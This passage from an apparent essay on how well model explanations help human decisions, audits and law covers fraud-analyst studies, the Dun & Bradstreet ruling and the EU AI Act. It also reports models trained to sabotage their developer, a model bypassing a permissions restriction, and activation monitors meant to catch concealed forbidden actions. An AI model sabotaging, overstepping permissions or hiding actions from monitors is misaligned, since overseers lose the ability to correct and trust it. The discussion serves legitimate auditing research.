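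In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that easier case with the methods Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and did not accuse either of two harmless models. The researchers conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

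## Evidence from working practice

Anthropic's auditors were looking for saboteurs that their colleagues had planted. Researchers have less control when they run tests in working practice, but they can study people doing their normal job with their usual data and model. Such tests are rare, and some lack a necessary comparison. In 2018, Lundberg and co-workers found that five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than without either. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that nobody in that study saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

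### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies at a large online retailer did include that comparison. The retailer's model gives each card payment a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617. Human analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see the cases where the model is least certain.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 past transactions to accept or decline. For 200 transactions the analysts saw only the payment details, and for another 200 they also saw the model's score. For the other 900 they saw the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest effect, in red if they raised the score and in green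 if they lowered it. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts were faster but no more accurate than a coin toss. Adding explanations appeared to restore most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain over the score alone as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not significant.

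Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the test with the same three analysts in a setting closer to their real work. They used 500 transactions for each condition, kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, and let the analysts escalate suspicious transactions to a senior colleague, as they normally can. They also added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and one listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

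Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, so the researchers also measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. With the costs they chose, it is

$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,F}{4\,G}$$

where B is the value of genuine orders that the analysts blocked, F the value of frauds they approved, and G the value of all genuine orders. A genuine order counts for four times its price because the customer will probably come back and spend three times as much again. Blocking one loses 0.8 times its price, since about half of the customers will pay another way and only a tenth will leave for good. Approving a fraud costs three times its price. These costs are partly estimates from the analysts.

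| Information shown | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% |
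| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score helped, saving 28 seconds per decision. About 22 of those seconds came from the analysts escalating fewer transactions, since each escalation adds ten minutes to the total. None of the explanations improved on the score alone by any measure of correctness, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos produced about the same results as the real explanations.

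In the table, LIME has the highest accuracy but also the highest loss, so the choice of measure matters. Approving every transaction would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if frauds and genuine orders have the same average value, this policy would have lost 13.2% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The analysts noticed a difference between real and placebo explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, but they were less confident when the explanations were placebos. Neither change in confidence affected how well they decided.

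The verdict changed between the two studies more because of the score than because of the explanations. Adding the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

The fraud rate explains part of the disagreement. Applying the error rates from the first study to a population with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77.0% with transaction details alone, 72.1% with the score, and 78.1 to 80.5% with explanations. Analysts are now more accurate with explanations than with the details alone, although none of their decisions have changed. But they are also still more accurate with explanations than with the score. Explanations remain better than the score under the retailer's costs too. Assuming equal order values, the analysts would have lost 13.8% of revenue with the score alone and 11.5 to 12.4% with explanations.

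The lead disappeared in the second study because the analysts did much better with the score alone. Explanations had looked useful in the first study because the analysts did so badly without them. They may have expected few frauds at first and misjudged a sample in which half were fraudulent, or they may have become used to the task by the second study. That low accuracy could also have been partly bad luck, since it came from only 200 transactions.

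The second verdict is better supported but not conclusive. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, in either direction, on the share caught. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with transaction details first, then the score, then the explanations, and the placebos last. Practice could therefore have inflated the benefit of the score. It should also have favoured the explanations over the score, which makes the finding that they did not help more convincing.

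In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the transaction. One had stopped using explanations that made no sense, and another had double-checked every explanation, which took time. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

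### Matching papers to reviewers

Ameet Talwalkar's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which took part in the second fraud study, also studied how conference organisers assign papers to reviewers. For each paper, a model scores reviewers by how similar their publications are to it. An organiser then picks from the highest-scoring reviewers, often in a hurry.

Because real organisers are hard to recruit, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed a substitute task for 271 online workers in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*. Participants had three minutes per question to read a short summary and choose which of three news articles it described. Each article had a similarity score beside it. In the 12 hard questions out of 16, the three articles covered the same subject and differed only in details. On these questions, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the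 time, no better than guessing.

| Help with the hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and highlights from an automatic summariser | 36.7% |
| Scores and highlights of sentences similar in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP lowered accuracy by 11 points. It highlighted the words that had affected the similarity score, but the score was useless on these questions, so the highlights often drew attention to the wrong parts of the text. In one question about a volcano, only the right article mentioned rising rivers, and the SHAP highlights did not make that detail stand out. The successful highlights compared the summary directly with the article and did not explain the model. People who saw them also answered faster than people who saw only scores.

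This is strong evidence against using SHAP to help people with this task. It is weaker evidence about real peer review, because the participants were not organisers and the researchers selected hard questions on which the model failed. They also designed the successful highlights for the task. People in the SHAP group were the most likely to complain of too many highlights, so showing fewer might have done less harm.

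Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, conclude from the two projects that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. That conclusion is too broad, because the projects tested only three attribution methods on tables and one on text. In both projects, people needed help mainly where the model was unsure or wrong, and explaining an unreliable score is unlikely to help anyone. The LSAT students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment read written arguments instead, and they made better decisions.

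Studies with working professionals are slow, partly because they take participants, such as the fraud analysts, away from their normal work. Chen and Talwalkar therefore suggest first screening explanation methods with a simulated user. This is a model trained to predict the right answer, such as whether a transaction is fraudulent, from everything a person would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, it probably contains little useful information for the task. In the fraud case, the results of this test agreed with the human results. The test cannot show whether people would use the information well, because the simulated user does not imitate human judgement.

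### How developers used explanations around 2020

Developers usually use explanations more than people such as fraud analysts, who work with a model that someone else built. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations and mostly wanted help with debugging. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. Most explanations went to engineers checking models before release, and very few reached the customers or patients the models affected.

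At one company that served banks, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to see whether a loan model relied on the features a person would use. The company had rejected LIME because its explanations often did not match people's intuition. More generally, organisations treated the judgement of experts in the field as the standard for a good explanation.

Choosing an explanation method because its results match intuition makes explanations less useful for debugging. A surprising explanation may come from a fault in the model, which is what engineers most need to know about. A company that chooses the method with the fewest surprises may therefore choose the one that hides the most faults. LIME's explanations can also vary with its random sampling, so a company that rejected LIME may have had a good reason, but it couldn't tell from a surprising explanation alone whether the method or the model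 was at fault.

Other methods failed for practical reasons. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was too slow, and it kept returning the same few unusual past customers, who had influenced everyone's premium.

Bhatt and colleagues relied on what people told them, whereas Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used an interpretable model with its own charts. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and credited participants for any sign of confusion or suspicion about one.

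| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Training data from 1994, too old for current use | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

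Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates how much the tools helped, because two of the problems can be seen without a chart: income data from 1994 may be out of date, and 20 mistakes are a small sample. For the four problems in the data, participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the readable model noticed the odd peak at age 38 but accepted it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

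Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident in the explanations and rated the model about as ready for release. Across all groups, about two thirds rated its readiness above the middle of the scale. Some participants referred to their general experience with such models, and others made up a story that fitted the chart.

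Neither part of the study had a group without charts, so it cannot show whether the tools left people better or worse off. However, the rearranged charts, which served as a kind of placebo, were nearly as good as real ones at persuading people to release the model. People who used the readable model's charts answered questions about them more accurately than people who used SHAP's. In a later paper, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused such tools or trusted them too much.

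### Satisfied users

In a more recent survey, published with their count of the literature, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods to describe a recent project. About 71% worked in universities and 18% in industry, so the survey is better evidence of how researchers work than of how companies do.

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to increase trust | 58.8% |
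| Wanted to debug or improve a model | 52.9% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to use or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 76.5% |

Of the 34 people who answered the survey, 26 found the method at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, so at least seven belong to both groups. These people may still have been right that the method helped, because an explanation can suggest a change that improves the model, and a user can see the improvement without knowing how to evaluate the explanation. But the survey did not ask for evidence of such improvements.

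Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part. Respondents could also choose which project to describe, and people tend to remember projects that worked. Someone who tried SHAP for an afternoon and learned nothing might not think of that as a project.

The 76.5% is good evidence that people will keep using these methods, but even a perfectly representative survey would be weak evidence that the methods work. Users can reliably report that a tool was pleasant or gave them ideas, but they rarely see how they would have done without it. Most people in every group of the matching experiment said the highlights were helpful, including those whose accuracy SHAP had lowered. The fraud analysts rated the quality of their information higher with explanations but made no better decisions.

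### Faults in real models

Satisfied users have had some real successes. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews built detectors for drivers' facial expressions. Heat maps showed that its detector for raised cheeks had learned to rely on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers had not planted this fault. They could inspect the maps for one video at a time but found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames, so they could easily have missed a rarer fault.

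Lapuschkin et al. (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. DeGrave et al. (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease and did worse on X-rays from new hospitals.

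Such cases prove that an explanation can lead a skilled person to a real fault that nobody planted. They answer the objection that planted faults are artificial, provided that someone confirms the fault without relying on the explanation. To do so, they could test the horse classifier on an image with the tag edited out, or a medical model on patients from elsewhere.

A case report cannot show how often explanations help teams find faults. If 50 teams study heat maps and three find a serious fault, readers will probably hear about those three, but not about the teams that missed a fault or spent a week on a suspicious patch that turned out to be harmless. Estimating the rate requires counting every attempt, including those on sound models.

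A case report also cannot show that the explanation was necessary. An engineer might have noticed the tags while looking through the horse photographs, and the loss of accuracy at new hospitals would have revealed a problem with the COVID-19 models without any heat map. The map may still have saved time by showing where to look. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to compare engineers who had the maps with engineers who examined the same model without them.

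**Could someone have guessed?** The guessing test that Karvonen and colleagues ran alongside CHIVE is a rough version of this comparison for language models. It used four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 2026 paper on the natural-language autoencoder:

- A model answered an English prompt in Russian. Its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language.
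- A model gave the correct answer to a calculation and ignored a calculator tool that had returned a wrong one. It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem.
- A model writing a rhyming couplet had a word in mind for the end of the second line before it began that line.
- A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning led to the right one. It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

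Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 each had ten attempts per behaviour, with five guesses in each attempt, and another model judged which guesses matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
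| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two models' training data predate the autoencoder paper, so the models could not have learned the answers from it, but the data could have included earlier work on similar behaviour. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes and may have unintentionally included the details that mattered. The results therefore probably overstate how easily an investigator starting from scratch would have found each cause.

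In the four cases, the autoencoder may have helped the investigators choose between several obvious ideas, which is valuable, but the cases do not show that it gave them an idea they would otherwise have missed. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model given 10 to 100 guesses could come close to the cause of almost any strange behaviour.

The guessing test covers only behaviour that someone has already noticed. Karvonen and colleagues note that a tool could also scan thousands of conversations and flag those with unusual activations, even when there is not yet any behaviour to describe. Developers also use these tools to look for things that may not appear in a model's output, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. A simple edit to the prompt cannot confirm such a finding, so developers usually report it with a warning about the tool's reliability.

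## What auditors and courts can take from explanations

A developer who explains her own model wants to find its faults, and she can try several methods until she learns something useful. An auditor often has to work from an explanation from the audited company. The company may have chosen the method, its settings and which results to show, and it may lose money if the auditor finds a fault. Someone challenging a loan refusal is in the same position, with less time and expertise.

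In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the developer's situation cooperative, since everyone wants the same thing, and the applicant's adversarial, since interests conflict. They argue that explanations of single decisions, such as those from LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods, have uses in cooperative situations but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

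### When the provider chooses the explanation

One argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. We expect a witness in court to tell the truth because there is a truth to tell, but several different explanations of a model's decision can all be correct. A company can therefore choose the one that suits it, and nobody can show that it chose wrongly.

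The lender from the introduction has this freedom because Shapley values compare the refused applicant with a reference group that the lender chooses. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and scores 35. The table assumes that income and debt are unrelated within each group.

| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
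| All applicants | £40,000 | £10,000 | 85 | −15 | −35 |
| Applicants with the same income | £30,000 | £10,000 | 65 | 0 | −30 |
| Applicants with the same debt | £40,000 | £20,000 | 45 | −10 | 0 |

All three calculations are correct, and a lender could defend each group as a fair comparison. A lender that expected complaints about how it treats debt could use the third calculation, in which debt appears to play no part.

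Besides the reference group, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show the effect of these choices on standard datasets. Four methods applied to the same prediction about a person's income gave different results for which of the 12 features mattered most. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, more than 100 counterfactual explanations existed for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision.

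On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An auditor who saw only the explanations might not notice that a model had learned nothing. These examples show that providers have a lot of freedom, but they don't show how often a company would gain by using it.

A provider can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, law students were willing to deploy a model based on such explanations, although almost nobody who saw the model itself was willing to. Günther and colleagues cite several other demonstrations, along with a 2024 paper by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg that found explanations hard to audit afterwards.

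Some counterfactuals can still be tested, so "pointless" is too strong a word for them. If the lender tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, she can test that claim. If she applies again with that income and the same debt, and is refused by the same model, she has evidence that the explanation was false. If the lender instead gives her a Shapley value of −35, she has no claim to check.

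### An auditor with access to the model

To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an auditor needs to submit inputs and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues point out that once she can do this, she no longer needs the company's explanation, because she can test the model's decisions directly.

For example, she could submit 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women. If the model approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women, it fails a test called demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Suppose 500 people in each group repaid their loans. If the model approves 450 of these men and 350 of these women, it also fails a test called equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who repay. She needs to choose the applications herself, since a company could supply a set on which its model looks fair.

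With full access to the code and training data, she could check that the company had calculated its Shapley values correctly. She still could not determine the right reference group, because none exists. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise her to ignore the company's explanations in this case too.

Bordt and colleagues' argument is convincing for explanations that the company supplies, but it does not rule out explanations that the auditor makes herself. With full access, she can choose the methods and settings, much as a developer can. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers debug. Explanations could help an auditor in the same way, by suggesting a problem she had not thought to test for.

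The auditing games with language models partly test this, since many of the auditors could read the model's activations with tools they chose. A natural-language autoencoder clearly helped in the game about the model that sought high scores, but in AuditBench white-box tools made almost no difference on average, and varied prompting worked best. Full access prevents the company from choosing the explanation, but the auditor may still learn little from her own tools. The advice to test the model directly is therefore sound even when nobody is trying to mislead her.

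Direct tests also have a weakness if the company runs the model and reports only the results, because the auditor then has to trust that the company used the same model on her test cases as on its customers. A recent case in Austria shows why that matters.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached this result. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the result she had asked it to explain.

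The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The agency argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after hers.

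The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which settled a long dispute. Three years earlier, Bordt and colleagues had written that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation, and that the Court of Justice would have to decide how much the GDPR did require.

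According to the judgment of 27 February 2025, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

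The Court suggested that, for credit scores, it might be acceptable to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance, as Austrian law had by generally denying people access whenever trade secrets were at stake. The procedure partly answers Bordt and colleagues' concern, because someone outside the company sees the information. But the authority might see only a formula and a written account of it. To check that the company applied that formula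 to CK, the authority would need to run the real system on her data.

The judgment requires explanations to be both concise and accurate, which can conflict when the model is complicated. As discussed in the introduction, Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every applicant only if the model is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data, the kind that credit agencies use.

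They suggest adding information about how stable the model's decisions are. The lender could tell the applicant that no change of up to £2,000 in her income or debt would have led to approval. That would rule out many possible models, which a single counterfactual may not do.

The other solution is a simpler model. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that if European law required strong explanations for high-risk uses, companies would have to give up black-box models there. The Court did not say this, and its suggestion about changes in the data would still allow complex models.

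### Article 86 of the AI Act

The judgment concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, such as a loan officer's decision that takes a credit score into account. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including credit scoring, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

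Article 86 requires an explanation of the whole decision, not just the model. A bank might have to say whether the officer treated a low score as decisive or as a reason to look more closely at the applicant's debts. SHAP could not supply this information, because it explains only how the model arrived at the score.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed several parts of the Act but did not change Article 86 or give it a new date. Another document, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that provisions not yet in force apply from 2 August 2026 unless the amendment postponed them. Formally, that includes Article 86.

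But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and the right will probably have little effect for most people. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

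### Whether the law requires evidence of usefulness

Neither the judgment nor Article 86 requires a company to show that its explanations work for the people who receive them. The judgment comes closer, because the Court said that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot fully do unless they understand the reasons for it. A court can still only read the explanation and judge whether it seems clear enough. Such impressions were unreliable in the experiments on trust, where people often rated an explanation highly when it had not helped them.

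The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify it. The Court's answer includes no such requirement. It noted that a different part of the same article lets people check whether their personal data are correct. That check would not show CK whether the agency had used the data as it described.

Researchers could test whether explanations serve the purpose that the Court described. They could give 200 people a refusal letter and a credit file, and also give half of them the company's explanation. Some refusals would rest on a planted error, such as a debt entered twice. The explanation would be useful if the people who received it contested more of the wrong refusals without contesting many more of the right ones. Under the GDPR, companies must be able to demonstrate that they process data transparently, so a regulator might ask for evidence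 like this. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 obliges the regulator to do so.

Existing research gives little reason to expect standard explanations to pass. Günther and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Freiesleben and co-authors which shows that post-hoc explanations are not enough to contest an algorithmic decision. An applicant can learn from a counterfactual, for instance, what would have led to approval, which helps her reapply. But to contest the refusal, she needs to know whether the lender made a mistake or treated her unlawfully. A counterfactual stating that £45,000 would have been enough could be true even if the lender required only £40,000 from other people with the same debt.

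### Laboratories that audit their own models

AI companies often audit the models they sell. Their researchers want to find faults before customers do, so audits within the company are largely cooperative. But people outside have to rely on what the company publishes, and the company has an interest in releasing the model.

Outside reviewers do not always have the access they need to check an explanation against the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, assessed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might act against people's interests in important settings in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different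 terms for future reviews. Such a review can find gaps in the company's reasoning but cannot check whether an interpretability tool described the model correctly.

Anthropic's system cards often cite activation-reading tools as evidence. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, quote an example in which a model had got around a restriction on what it was allowed to do. Anthropic reported, based on the model's internal activity, that the model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

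An explanation that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought this was allowed is reassuring only because it implies that the model would stop if it knew otherwise. In their experiment with CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools did not help predict the effects of such changes, so they consider the tools weak evidence for the implied claim.

One way to check the reassuring interpretation is to tell the model explicitly that the bypass is forbidden and run the task again. Suppose the model used the bypass in 20 of 30 attempts before the ban. If it then uses it in only one of 30, the interpretation gains support, but if it still uses it in 18, the interpretation is probably wrong. The test is imperfect because an explicit ban might also make the model suspect that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that change only the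 suspected cause are often difficult to design.

Timing can also weaken the evidence, because researchers often read the activations after the model has acted. A model that represents its past behaviour as deceptive may not have intended to deceive at the time.

Most of these case studies also don't report what a careful person would have concluded from the transcript alone, so there is no baseline for judging what the tool added. If the model had written "I'll use the other account, since the task requires it", the tool might only have repeated what was already visible. Confirmation from a second source can be valuable, but it is different from discovering something the transcript does not reveal.

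Karvonen and colleagues advise developers to state which findings were visible in the transcript and which came only from the tool. They also recommend testing claims about causes by changing the prompt or the activations, and treating untested claims as only suggestive. They still think the tools are worth using, because no other method provides evidence about a model's internal states. Investigators working on system cards can also focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the CHIVE experiment.

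### Monitors that read activations

Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text to monitor its models in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that these tools are becoming the basis of such monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months.

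A monitor can be useful without being very reliable, as long as something else checks what it flags. Suppose the model conceals a forbidden action in 100 of a million conversations. A monitor that detects 60% of these and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others would flag 60 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. Investigators could read all of the roughly 1,060 flagged conversations and find 60 problems they might have missed. But the monitor would still miss 40, so a company could not rely on it alone. If a company published its monitor's actual detection and false alarm rates, outsiders could judge how much protection it provides.

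Lindsey thinks white-box monitors are becoming more urgent because the alternative, reading what models write, may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a good reason to develop white-box monitors, but it also makes them harder to evaluate. If transcripts reveal less, a monitor can add more to what readers find in them without having become any more accurate. Developers would therefore need to report how many known cases a monitor misses as well as how much it adds to reading the transcript.
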